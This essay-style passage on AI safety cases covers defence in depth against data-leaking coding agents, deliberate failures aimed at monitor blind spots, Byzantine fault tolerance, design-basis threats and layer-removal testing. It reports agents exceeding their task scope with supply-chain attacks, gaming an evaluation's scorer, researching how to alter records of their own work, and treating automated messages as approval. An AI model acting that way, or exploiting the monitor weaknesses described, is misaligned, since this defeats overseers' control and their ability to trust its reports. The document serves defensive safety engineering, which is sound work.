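The safety case therefore treats the whole model as a single part that may fail in any way, rather than dividing it into parts, and relies on safeguards outside it. NASA guidance by Hodson and colleagues similarly bars designers from assuming that a failed component will behave in some convenient way, unless NASA agrees to a narrower assumption about how it can fail. The guidance warns against analysing only mild failures, such as a component that stops working, and overlooking one that acts when it shouldn't. An AI developer would make the same mistake by planning for an agent that crashes but not for one that sends customers' data to a stranger.

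If the outside safeguards hold against any behaviour by the model, the safety argument still applies after retraining, because the company never relied on the old model's behaviour. That standard is hard to meet because a capable model may look for weaknesses in its safeguards. A barrier that has withstood only ordinary mistakes hasn't yet met it.

The coding agent shows how demanding the strict version can be. The company's figure of ten attempted leaks a year is an assumption about the model's behaviour. If the model may fail in any way, the company has to allow for an attempt in each of the agent's 5,000 tasks a year. To keep leaks to one in 1,000 years, the safeguards would then have to reduce the risk by a factor of five million instead of 10,000. Permissions and network isolation together reduce it by a factor of 1,000, and the company could not count any reduction from a monitor that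 is itself an AI model.

Adding ordinary layers is a poor way to close a gap of that size. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest changing what the system does so that simple safeguards are enough. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians and cyclists the way a car in traffic does. The coding company could give the agent invented customer records and keep the real ones on a system with no connection to it. The agent would be less useful for some tasks, such as investigating a fault that affects one customer, but the company would no longer have to estimate how often the agent attempts a leak.

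This is too strict for moderate harms, where a developer can reasonably base a decision on a measured rate of misbehaviour with a generous margin. For catastrophic or irreversible harms, the developer should assume the worst about the model and accept the restrictions that follow.

### When the outside safeguards are also AI

The strongest objection is that the safeguards outside the model increasingly contain AI models, because simple programs can't recognise many of the harms that matter. OpenAI's reviewer model and investigative agent are examples. Moving a safeguard outside one model achieves little if the safeguard depends on another model that nobody understands either.

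Bloomfield and Rushby accept the problem and distinguish between guards that engineers can assure by conventional means and guards that rely on AI and so can't provide strong assurance. A conventional navigation system can keep a drone inside a permitted area, whatever the AI flying it decides, but a guard for a self-driving car usually needs AI to locate other road users. Similarly, if someone asks a model to rewrite an essay, a guard may be unable to tell whether the model is helping a non-native speaker or a plagiarist, since the text could be the same in both cases.

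A guard can also depend on AI without containing any. Suppose a simple program blocks every outgoing file labelled "customer data". If the agent applies the labels, even a flawless program will let through any customer data the agent fails to label. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar problem in a car, where a guard checks each manoeuvre against the same AI-generated picture of the road that the car used to plan it. If a pedestrian is missing from the picture, the guard will allow a manoeuvre that hits them. A reviewer therefore has to check where a safeguard gets its information as well as how it works.

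Replacing the AI guards with people is not a complete solution. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that human supervisors tend either to ignore an automated system or to trust it completely.

Their preferred design uses AI guards but doesn't make them the last line of defence. Nuclear plants are arranged similarly: a control system runs the reactor, a second system intervenes if conditions approach the edge of the safe range, and a simpler, highly assured system shuts the reactor down if both fall short. The second system makes shutdowns rarer, which matters because they are disruptive and expensive, but the third provides the final assurance. An AI monitor could similarly catch most of an agent's problems early, so that a crude limit on payments or data transfers seldom has to stop legitimate work.

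This design works when a simple program can recognise the final harmful act, such as a payment above a fixed sum or a connection to an outside computer. It doesn't work for dangerous advice in an ordinary conversation, or for a subtle flaw that an agent introduces into important software. Conventional tools may find some such flaws, but only the kinds they can check for. Here, every safeguard that can assess the content may be an AI model or a person who relies on one. The safety case then has to claim less. If the possible harm is catastrophic, the developer should restrict who can use the model or what they can use it for until someone can build a safeguard that doesn't share the model's weaknesses.

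## Failures that are not random

If a model may fail in any way, it may also fail at the worst moment. Most of the calculations so far treated failures as chance events with a stable average rate. That assumption is right for a worn-out disk but can be badly wrong for an agent that chooses when to fail.

### Random, systematic and deliberate failures

A random failure comes from wear or chance. Nobody can predict when one disk in a monitoring server will fail, but a company with thousands of disks can estimate how many will fail each year. A spare disk protects the server because two disks seldom wear out on the same day.

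A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the design and recurs whenever the same conditions arise. Suppose a programmer's error makes a monitor skip all its checks on 29 February. Every server that runs the program, including the spares, will fail on that date. The failure rate depends only on how often that date occurs, which is one day in 1,461.

In a deliberate failure, an agent chooses when or where to act because it expects a safeguard to fail then or there. The agent doesn't need to have feelings or bear a grudge. An agent that knew the monitor fails on 29 February could wait for that day and succeed every time, although the monitor works on more than 99.9% of days.

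### When an average stops being informative

Suppose a monitor misses 1% of the harmful actions in a large and varied test. If an agent's harmful actions resemble the test cases, about one in 100 will get through. But the monitor may have missed one particular kind of action every time and caught everything else. If an agent uses only that kind, all of its harmful actions will get through, even though the company measured the 1% correctly.

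The agent doesn't have to be very good at choosing. If it picks an action from the blind spot in a share *q* of its attempts and otherwise acts at random, then:

**P(miss) = q + (1 − q) × 0.01**

With *q* at one tenth, the monitor misses about 11% of attempts, eleven times the measured rate.

Mathematical guarantees for alignment usually promise that a trained system will be right in all but a small fraction of cases, written ε (epsilon). Standard learning theory assumes that these errors fall at random among the cases the system meets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that the worst case for safety is a sufficiently advanced model that can strategically control which cases it gets wrong.

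AISI's researchers have also described a way to account for this when people judge an AI's answers. The procedure assumes that the people are wrong on some unknown fraction of questions and checks whether the result could be reversed if those errors fell on the worst possible questions. If it could, the procedure reports that the answer is uncertain. A reviewer can assess a monitor the same way, by assuming that the agent does only the things the monitor missed in testing and checking whether the harm would follow.

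For the coding agent, with its ten attempted leaks a year, the results are severe:

| What the agent can choose | Leaks per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.001 |
| Actions that monitoring misses | 0.01 |
| The same, plus times when the network isolation is down | 1 |
| The same, plus data that the permissions fail to protect | 10 |

The agent acts as a common cause of failure because its choices make the layers fail on the same occasions, even though no layer has become less effective.

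How much an agent can choose depends partly on what happens after a failed attempt. If the company shuts the agent down the first time the monitor catches it, an agent that guesses blindly has a 1% chance of getting past it. If the company blocks each attempt but lets the agent continue, 100 independent guesses give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and it can then repeat whatever worked. Other agents' attempts also help it if the agents can share what they learn, as they did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

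Some safeguards, such as a fixed cap on outgoing data, offer an agent little to choose from because they apply to every action equally.

### Byzantine fault tolerance

Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it may do anything at all, including sending different information to different parts of a system. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The generals need a procedure that meets two conditions:

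- all loyal lieutenants obey the same order;
- if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

With three generals, a single traitor can defeat any procedure. Suppose the first lieutenant receives the order to attack, and the second lieutenant tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. He must obey a loyal commander, so he has to attack in either case. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who receives the order to retreat must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

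A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell one another which order they received, and each follows the majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they all have the same three reports and make the same decision.

Withstanding *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals, so one traitor requires four generals and two require seven. This applies when a traitor can misreport what another general said. If the generals sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, the loyal ones can agree no matter how many traitors there are.

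An oversight system has this problem wherever several machines must act on the same information. Suppose three servers share a list of the research jobs that staff have stopped. An agent that took control of one server could make it report a job as stopped to the second server and as running to the third. Either a fourth server or signed messages would let the uncompromised servers agree on a single list, and signed messages are probably cheaper.

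Using four copies of one model as reviewers, however, does not justify the claim that the group can withstand one treacherous reviewer. The rule assumes a limit on how many reviewers misbehave. If whatever makes one copy misbehave also affects the other three, all four will misbehave.

The proof of the general rule explains why the number of copies doesn't help. Lamport and colleagues imagine a procedure that lets, say, nine generals withstand three traitors among them. Three generals could then use it by each playing three of the nine parts. A traitor among the three would control only three parts, which the procedure can withstand. But no procedure lets three generals withstand a traitor, so the one for nine can't exist either. The limit depends on how many separate parties control the parts, and four copies of a model may count as only one party.

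Mixing models helps only if enough of them are unrelated. If a company takes ten reviewers from three families of models, at least four must come from the same family. A group of ten can tolerate at most three faulty or malicious members, so a flaw common to that family would affect too many reviewers. The company would need at least four families, and it would struggle to show that they were unrelated, because different companies' models often make the same mistakes.

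Byzantine methods also ensure only that loyal reviewers agree, which is not enough for a safety case. If four loyal reviewers all mistake a data theft for routine maintenance, they will agree to allow it. Lamport and colleagues deliberately do not define what makes a plan bad, so the safety case must separately show that the reviewers can recognise the harm.

### The design-basis threat

Nuclear security, which protects plants and materials from theft and sabotage, starts by specifying what adversaries are assumed to be able to do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains the method in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021). A design-basis threat describes the intentions and capabilities of the adversaries that a facility's defences must withstand, who can include insiders with authorised access. According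 to the IAEA, operators of high-risk facilities can use this description to develop attack scenarios.

As with staged leak attempts, engineers don't have to estimate how often attackers will come. The method also limits the abilities an attacker is assumed to have. No defence can withstand an attacker with unlimited abilities, so an operator who had to assume one could never open a plant.

An AI model with an account and work to do resembles an insider. For the coding agent, an equivalent statement might contain the following:

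| Part of the statement | What the company assumes |
|---|---|
| Aim | The agent tries to copy customers' data to an outside computer before anyone can stop it |
| Skill | It can do at least what the best test of the model, with safeguards off, has shown, plus a margin |
| Knowledge | It knows everything in the documents and code it can read, including any description of the monitoring |
| Access | It can use its own account and every service that the account can reach |
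| Allies | Every other agent based on the same model may help it, but no member of staff will |
| Time | It can make an attempt in any task during the six months that the safety case covers |
| Exclusions | It can't break modern encryption |
| Review | The company revises the statement before adding a new model or tool, and after any relevant incident |

The exclusions show a reviewer what the claim does not cover. This statement leaves out a dishonest administrator, for example, so the safety case gives no assurance against one. The company may have good reasons for leaving that out, but it has to state that it did.

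The assumption about skill goes out of date fastest. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A company that based its statement on GPT-5.6 Sol would have assumed that such a network would withstand an attack.

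The result is weaker evidence about a complete oversight stack. The simulated network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI responded to alerts. AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards and turned off one of Windows' security features, and an error in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, AISI regards the results as the models' minimum abilities, which is a good reason to add a margin. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Statements about an AI agent should probably be considered outdated even sooner.

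### The argument for assuming an adversarial model

A design-basis threat specifies an adversary, but a developer may doubt that its model is one. The argument for assuming so has five steps:

1. The possible harm is so severe that the safety case can't rely on the model's good behaviour alone.
2. The model is capable of finding cases in which a safeguard fails.
3. Nobody can show with enough confidence that it won't look for them.
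4. If it does look, the safeguards' average failure rates will understate the risk, perhaps enormously.
5. The safety case should therefore assume that the model looks for such cases, using the abilities set out in the design-basis threat.

The argument covers only severe harms, so a company needn't assume a hostile agent if the worst outcome is a lost draft. The claim about averages is arithmetic, but people can reasonably dispute whether models can find the gaps and whether they would try.

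Zero Energy is strong evidence of attackers' ability on networks, but weaker evidence of agents' ability against monitors. An attacker on a network can see which attempts succeed, whereas an agent may never see a monitor's verdict. A developer that shows its agents every verdict loses this advantage.

Whether models would try is harder to settle, but AISI's September 2026 simulations suggest that unrequested harmful action is not rare. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. These rates therefore can't replace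 the coding company's assumed rate of one task in 500, but they make it hard to argue that the initiating event is too unlikely to plan for.

OpenAI found the opposite ranking in its own alignment tests, where Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Both results may be correct, because the tests differ, and a safety case that cited only one would mislead its reviewer.

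#### The objection from motive

Critics of the adversarial assumption can point out that the misconduct seen so far looks more like chasing a reward than planned subversion. In the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents wanted a passing score, often on impossible tasks, and nothing in that finding suggests that they planned to escape human control.

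Confusion may explain other cases. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the evaluation's instructions told its model Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. After an incident in AISI's own testing, the researchers weren't sure when the agent had realized that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In the September simulations, Astra often asked permission before attacking, which a model secretly working against its overseers would be unlikely to do.

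If this diagnosis is right, developers may have easier remedies than planning for an adversary that doesn't exist. They could remove impossible tasks, repair the scorers and give clearer instructions. Planning for an adversary requires the company to restrict the agent's tools and access, and most of the work those restrictions prevent would have been harmless.

The consequences of an action don't depend on the motive behind it. Hugging Face suffered the same breach whether the agents were pursuing a better score or something more sinister. AISI took a similar view of its own incident before the investigation had finished, writing that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new; that alone warrants attention".

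Seeking a reward can also lead agents to make choices that render average failure rates useless. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Agents also extensively researched how to alter the records of their own work, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. An agent like this will search for weaknesses in any safeguard that stands between it and its score, and the threat to that safeguard is much the same whether the agent is hostile or only determined.

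Even Astra's requests for permission partly support the reply. When it asked, an automated message told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. A company can't count an approval step as a layer of protection if nobody is there to refuse a request.

Motive still matters because it helps predict which safeguards an agent will test. An agent that wants a high score, for example, has no obvious reason to attack a barrier that doesn't affect the score. Knowing the motive also guides repairs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants investigators to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.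 AISI's *Our priority research areas* separates the problem of designing systems that don't attempt harmful actions from the problem of stopping such actions even when systems may attempt them. Understanding motives helps mostly with the first problem, so a developer shouldn't treat a reassuring account of motive as a reason to remove a barrier.

A developer can adjust the design-basis threat to the severity of the harm. For serious but bounded harms, such as a leak of one company's data, it should include at least the behaviour that investigators have already seen, in which an agent persistently searches for a way round whatever blocks its goal and cooperates with other agents to find it. For catastrophic harms, it should also include an agent patient enough to behave well for months until it has a good opportunity. There is much less evidence for such an agent, but evidence would be hard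 to obtain because the agent would look just like a well-aligned one until it acted.

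## What tests can show about a stack's failure tolerance

Records of normal work won't reveal an agent that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to cause harm, so a developer has to stage the failures it wants to learn about. The developer needs evidence that the harm won't happen even if a particular safeguard fails. Seeing the complete stack work is poor evidence of this, because one good layer can hide the weakness of all the others.

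### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the coding company stages 3,000 leak attempts and its stack stops them all. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each attempt gets through with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance of *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which gives the rule of three:

**no failures in n trials → failure rate below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence**

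The 3,000 clean trials therefore support an upper limit of 0.001 on the failure rate at 95% confidence, meaning that a stack with a higher failure rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The company's target allows one leak in 10,000 attempts, so it needs 30,000 clean trials. If one attempt gets through, the limit rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, and the company needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

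The rule depends on assumptions that AI tests easily break. The trials have to be independent. If the company writes 30 attempts and rewords each of them 100 times, and the rewordings succeed or fail together, it has effectively run 30 trials and can claim only a limit of about 0.1. The staged attempts also have to resemble the ones the agent would make, which is doubtful if the agent can choose what to attempt. The stack has to stay the same throughout, so retraining the monitor halfway means starting the count again. Somebody also has to notice every failure, because an undetected leak will be counted as a success.

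Even when all these assumptions hold, testing can't establish the lowest failure rates that safety engineers ask for. Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours. Supporting that limit by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one machine running day and night, or 34 years for 10,000 machines. Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that testing cannot measure reliability at this level.

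Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered a program that has run for a time *T* without failing. If we began by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then:

**P(no failure during a further time t) = T ÷ (T + t)**

A monitor that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of lasting another. For a 99% chance, it would need 99 failure-free years. Littlewood and Strigini argued that, for the most demanding claims, other evidence such as a careful development process couldn't make up for the missing operating time.

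An AI developer can realistically test for failure rates as low as one in 1,000, and perhaps one in 100,000 if the trials are cheap. This limit is a good reason to test whether a stack still works after losing a layer, because the failure rate claimed for each weakened stack can be high enough to test.

### Switching layers off

The direct test is to disable a layer, stage the initiating event and see whether the remaining layers prevent the harm. Suppose the coding company has expanded its stack to six layers besides alignment: account permissions, network isolation, a cap on outgoing data, a filter on commands, a monitor and a human responder. It wants to limit the probability of harm to 0.001 for each weakened stack, which takes 3,000 trials without harm per stack.

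| Layers switched off | Combinations | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 18,000 |
| Two | 15 | 45,000 |
| Three | 20 | 60,000 |

The computing time is manageable. If a trial takes ten minutes and the company runs 100 at a time, the 63,000 trials for one and two missing layers take a little over four days. Staff time is the bottleneck. The responder has work to do in only ten of the 21 combinations, because the rest switch off either the responder or the monitor that sends the alerts. But if one in ten trials from those ten combinations reaches the responder and takes ten minutes to handle, that is still 500 hours of work, and staff would soon learn that most alerts are drills.

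To pass, a stack also has to fail much less often than the limit allows. A stack that fails once in 1,000 attempts has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure, and to have an even chance it must fail less than once in 4,000. The company's original three layers would do badly, because with isolation off the other two let through one attempt in 100, so about 30 of the 3,000 would succeed. This result would be useful because counting the layers had suggested that the stack survived this failure.

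The company also can't be 95% confident that all 21 limits are correct, because each has its own chance of being wrong. To reach that confidence, it needs about 6,000 trials per combination, or about 127,000 in total.

A design that needs fewer trials is to let every layer record its verdict without acting on it. If at least three layers would have stopped the agent in each of 3,000 attempts, at least one would still have done so with any two layers missing, so one set of trials covers all 21 combinations. But an agent that is never blocked has no reason to try another approach. The company could use the recorded verdicts to find the weakest combinations and then run the full test on those.

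Whichever design it chooses, the company has to remove at the same time everything that a single cause would disable. If one service configures both the permissions and the isolation, a test that switches off only one of them leaves out the most likely failure, which is losing both. Switching a layer off also doesn't reproduce every way it can fail. It imitates a monitor that has crashed and sends nothing, but not one that misjudges an attack and reports it to the responder as safe. Some trials should therefore replace the layer's output with a wrong answer.

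Unlike OpenAI's evaluation of July 2026, these tests should run in an environment where a successful attack harms nobody. The coding company can use invented customer records and a decoy computer outside its network. But if the agent notices that the records are invented, it may behave differently than it would with real ones.

### Why separate and older results don't add up

Developers usually test each layer separately, which is easier to organise. With 3,000 clean trials for each of six layers, the company would again run 18,000 trials and could claim a limit of 0.001 for each layer's failure rate. Multiplying these limits gives one failure in a billion billion. No experiment supports that number, which depends entirely on the layers failing independently.

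Testing each layer separately also gives the monitor a different mix of attempts than it would get after the earlier layers had filtered them. Such tests are still useful for finding defects in a layer, but they don't show what happens when another layer is missing.

A new model invalidates many of the old test results, because the trials sampled what the old model would try. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's existing tests hadn't captured the failures of a long-running model whose individual steps had looked acceptable. OpenAI sensibly turned those failures into new tests before it restored limited access, but those tests cover only that model's failures.

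Some test results stay valid longer than others. If a program blocks all transfers above 100 records whatever the agent says, last year's tests of the cap remain good evidence unless the new model can access the program or its settings. Results for a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may be worthless, because the new model may reason differently or write down less of its reasoning. A safety case should give each result an expiry condition, such as a new model, a new tool or a change of configuration. A company that replaced its agent every two months would have to run about 1,000 trials a day to repeat all 63,000 for each new agent.

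In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to assess model behaviour and validate its safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also assessed paused workloads individually before letting them resume. Smaller runs can expose a badly configured sandbox with less compute, but they can't show that the sandbox will contain a model with abilities that only the largest run produces. The developer therefore has to repeat the tests as training proceeds.

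### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for what a safety case for frontier training should contain, in three parts: technical safeguards, operational practices, and investigations of misalignment incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* concentrates on the operational practices. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, outlines the whole list. The guidelines contribute very unequally to a claim about failure tolerance:

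| Guideline | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Review training tasks and stop rewarding cheating | Fewer initiating events, but no evidence about the layers |
| Measure alignment, and block a run if the model recognises tests too often | The same, plus a warning when test results are unreliable |
| Run worst-case stress tests | Realistic attempts to use when a layer is off |
| Keep automated graders from seeing the model's reasoning | Less risk that training weakens monitoring |
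| Attack the sandbox and every service the model can touch | Good evidence about containment, and a way to find shared services |
| Monitor live, and miss as little as possible | Evidence about one layer |
| Store transcripts so that nobody can alter them | Protection against an agent that corrupts the evidence for several layers |
| Pause a run if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time | Direct support: the stack survives an absent responder |
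| Ask for dissenting views before the run | A chance to find failures that nobody listed |
| Give several senior managers a veto | No evidence about the layers |
| Hold those managers accountable, including in performance reviews | No evidence, but a reason to look for it |
| Be able to pause and roll back | Recovery, if it is fast enough |
| Trace where a misaligned model's output was used | A way to find one cause behind several models' failures |
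| List the residual risks completely | A record of the failures the stack does not survive |
| Escalate, investigate and disclose incidents | Corrections to the safety case afterwards |

The automatic pause is the best item for this purpose because it provides a backup when one particular layer fails. It is also easy to test. Staff can stage an urgent alert, tell the person on call to ignore it, and see whether the run stops. The pause doesn't help when the monitor misses the misbehaviour, because there is no alert to acknowledge.

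Hiding the model's reasoning from graders keeps training meant to improve the first layer from damaging the monitor. Tracing where a misaligned model's output was used serves a similar purpose, because if the model graded or wrote training data for both its successor and the successor's reviewer, both may have inherited the same flaw.

IT之家 reports that the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each be able to block a run. These vetoes are less valuable than their number suggests, because each adds little unless the person who holds it examines different evidence.

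None of these accounts mentions requiring tests with a layer switched off. In November, OpenAI wrote that it checks at every stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, and that a model needs a safety review to advance. But if the company evaluates the protections only when they are all working, it hasn't tested its claim that other layers help when one fails. The listed practices are good, and adding tests with a layer removed would provide evidence for failure tolerance.

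Thezvi welcomes the list as far better than current practice but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The most useful proposed change is to count attempts as misalignment incidents even if a safeguard blocked them or the model strategically gave up. A record without these attempts would understate how often the safeguard layers are used. OpenAI has begun to disclose incidents, and *Safety Systems*, its index of safety work, lists a framework for reporting misalignment that came with six initial reports.

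### Safety cases from other developers

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a more complete argument about a model working against its developer, though both date from 2025. Google DeepMind's researchers tested whether models could get round oversight and understand their own situation, two abilities that a scheming model would need. They argued that a model that failed these tests was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming. This argument makes the other layers almost irrelevant, since a model that cannot scheme never challenges them, but it no longer applies once a model passes the tests.

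In its pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. Anthropic didn't consider these points sufficient alone, so it also examined each of the most plausible routes to harm. This structure is better for assessing failure tolerance, because a reviewer can take each route, remove one of the protections the argument relies on, and check whether anything else would stop the model. Google DeepMind's argument, however, has a clearer test for when it no longer applies.

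A company that buys a model needs this information too, because it has to build its own safety case around someone else's component. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the Google DeepMind argument as a potential component of such a case, and finds that customers would benefit from safety cases for the models they buy but that frontier developers don't provide them. Without a safety case for the model, the coding company can measure how well its own permissions perform, but has to guess how often the model will attempt actions they need to block.

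### What safety engineers criticise

Most safety cases that AI researchers have sketched justify a system after it has been built. Feakins and colleagues consider this a serious departure from engineering practice. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. A developer who finds no dangerous behaviour just before release has much weaker evidence of safety, because a clean test result can't distinguish a well-designed system from a badly designed one that fails once in 10,000 attempts.

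Feakins and colleagues also found faults in the arguments themselves. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Another proposal would split the safety case into components, such as one for pretraining, which could hide connections between early decisions and later failures. For example, a developer's choice of training data may affect both an agent and the model that monitors it. They add that none of the AI safety case research they cite had passed formal peer review.

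To show a better method, they outlined a case in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing an argument as a tree. The top goal is that the AI system doesn't lead to a catastrophic impact. The level below covers two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument groups the controls for each event by whether they apply during development, during deployment or after it. Every branch ends in evidence from existing research, so a reader can trace any claim to the results that support it.

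Their discussion of weapons knowledge shows how they would reduce one risk in steps:

1. A model learns about dangerous topics from its training data, and the developer can't completely remove them.
2. Training with human feedback discourages the model from sharing what it knows, but imperfectly.
3. Deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about its safety rules before it answers, reduces the remaining risk.
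4. A named person decides whether to accept what is left, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users.

This is much clearer than a list of test scores because it explains why each measure is there. It is weaker as an argument about failure tolerance, because the second and third steps both train the same model, and one flaw in how that training generalises could defeat both. Feakins and colleagues cite a study in which deliberative alignment cut a measured rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. That is a large improvement for one technique, but the case would still need to show what stops the remaining attempts.

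Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, fear that developers will address the wrong risks. They report that modern aircraft accidents have come from safety requirements that didn't cover the hazards, and that none has come from a failure of verification, the step in which engineers check that a system meets those requirements. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers hadn't dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. A removal test has the same weakness, because it covers only the failures and harms that somebody thought of. An AI company could test all 21 combinations of missing layers against data leaks and never consider whether its agent might insert a flaw into a customer's software.

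The other two dangers on Bloomfield and Rushby's list are inadequate techniques and poor communication with the public. None of the company or national frameworks they examined mentioned compensating for a weak component with a strongly assured one. The frameworks relied on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and on adjusting the model afterwards. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to "the fox guarding the henhouse". OpenAI's newer policies describe several layers outside the model, so the criticism no longer applies in full. The concern about techniques remains because developers still rely heavily on red teaming to test those layers.

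### Defeaters that testing leaves open

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case, which the case must answer or accept as residual doubt. Writing defeaters down turns vague unease into something a developer can test or decide about. Barrett and colleagues tried this for a fictional company that makes robots to work beside people and wants an AI coding agent to write the robots' software. They withdrew their case's inherited justification for oversight and revised the defeaters. They also raised three timing problems with the claim that the company could take down the agent's work.

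The first defeater was the time between detection and response. OpenAI's Control Room can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If the coding agent could copy the customer records in 20 seconds, the data would be gone before an equally fast system cut it off, even if the responder decided instantly. The company therefore can't count monitoring and response as a layer against this leak, although both might work perfectly in a drill that only checks whether the responder presses the button. Lowering the transfer speed limit or holding large transfers for approval could remove this defeater.

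Capabilities may grow while the safety case is still in force. A case that covers six months may start with an agent that can't get past the isolation and end with one that can, because staff have given it better tools. Code already in shipped products is also a concern. If the agent has put a flaw into a robot's software, switching the agent off doesn't fix the robots that customers are using. Recovering from this harm requires a record of what the agent wrote and a way to replace it everywhere before the flaw hurts someone.

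The coding company's own list might look like this, for the claim that any one layer can fail without causing a leak:

| Defeater | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| The leak is over before anyone can respond | Timed trials that use the fastest transfer the network allows |
| The agent improves while the case is in force | New trials after every new tool, and an early expiry date |
| The agent has already put a hidden route into released software | A record of all its code, and a rehearsed recall |
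| One cause disables the missing layer and another | Trials that remove the shared service, not just the layer |
| The model that wrote the test attacks has the monitor's blind spots | Attacks from people or an unrelated model |

The last of these may become more common. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models.

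Some defeaters will stay open, because nobody can prove that the testers have thought of every kind of attack. The company then has to decide whether it can accept the remaining doubt. Recording the doubt doesn't make the deployment safer, but limiting the possible harm makes the doubt easier to accept. For instance, the company could let the agent reach only a small part of the customer records.

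### False confidence or exposed gaps

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks safety cases are the wrong tool. As Feakins and colleagues report his view, they have bad effects on how people reason, and developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, gathered throughout development, but they accept that the danger is real. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely confirms a decision already made.

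In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people who prepared it had missed the serious fire risk. A public review in 2009 found that they had broadly assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

AI developers may be more exposed to this problem than the air force was. Barrett and colleagues warn that faster development leaves less time for scrutiny, and that AI can now write documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them. A good safety case used to show that its authors understood the system, but it may no longer do so. OpenAI requires an approved case for every research job that involves agents, which makes it tempting to let an agent write it.

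Barrett and colleagues propose requiring the decision-maker to demonstrate understanding of the case separately, by explaining it, reasoning with it, predicting from it, challenging it and revising it. They would record what that person doesn't understand and whether it matters. They would also look for simplifications in the argument and ask whether each is true enough for the decision. The assumption that layers fail independently is a good one to check, since it may be acceptable when the potential loss is a draft but not when it is a catastrophe.

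The team's own trial of its method gives some support to the view that safety cases expose gaps. Working through the method led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. But they tried it on only two scenarios, one of them fictional, and the people who judged the results had helped design the method. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone.

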